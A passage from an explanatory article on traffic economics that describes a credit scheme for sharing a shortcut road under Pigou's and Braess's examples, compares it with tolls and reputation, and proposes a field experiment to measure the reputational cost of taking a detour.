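This gives drivers something that a controller who assigns routes at random cannot. Suppose that on half of all days a driver minds each minute three times as much as on the other half, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. At Pigou's optimum the fast road takes 30 minutes and the slow one 60. Under random assignment, the average burden is 45 weighted minutes. If he takes the fast road on urgent days and the slow one on the others, it is

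½ · 1.5 · 30 + ½ · 0.5 · 60 = 37.5,

or 17% less, although he spends the same time on the road. In Salazar and colleagues' simulations, the saving was between 14% and 20%.

In the 4,000-driver example, the average trip is shortest when 500 drivers take the shortcut, so a driver should spend seven credits to use it and earn one for taking an old route. Drivers would then take turns using the shortcut. The average trip would be hardly quicker than under a ban, but each driver could save his turn for a day when it mattered, such as the day of a job interview. Salazar and colleagues' proofs cover only two parallel roads, so they do not guarantee that the credits would work on Braess's network.

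The credit replaces reputation with a formal record. Cooperation lasts in Berliant's repeated game only if commuters can observe each other's past choices. Here the operator's accounts track those choices instead, so nobody has to recognise a car, remember it or disapprove of its driver. The record also deters habitual use better than a bad reputation does, because the hundredth trip takes as many credits as the first.

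Salazar and colleagues prefer credit to money because tolls burden people with low incomes more and do not allow for how urgent a trip is. Tolls do allow for urgency in part, since a driver in a hurry can choose to pay, but willingness to pay also depends on income. The credit scheme, by contrast, gives everyone the same chances to earn credit.

The result comes from mathematics and simulations of drivers who plan rationally and whose dislike of delay differs only with their daily urgency. They travel a fixed number of times, so none makes an extra trip to earn credit. The operator would also need to track every car. Where informal disapproval already exists, credit could weaken it, as Bénabou and Tirole found for payments in general.

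### How to test whether being seen matters

Researchers in Enschede, Helsinki and Amsterdam used an app to record participants' routes but did not show them to the participants' colleagues or neighbours. To test the effect of reputation, an employer could give all its car commuters the same advice and randomly divide them into two groups. In one group, a weekly list would name those who had taken the detour. In the other, each person would see only their own record.

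If the researchers also varied the length of the detour, they could express the effect in minutes. Suppose commuters on the public list accepted an 8-minute detour as often as the others accepted a 5-minute one. The 3-minute difference would be a direct estimate of the reputational penalty p. Separate lists of those who took the detour and those who refused it would show whether people care more about honour or about stigma.

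Such a trial would need far more people than the earlier ones had. If each driver made one decision, reliably detecting a rise in compliance from 31% to 41% would take about 360 drivers in each group. Observing each driver for several weeks would reduce that number, but not in proportion to the added observations, because the same person tends to make the same choice.
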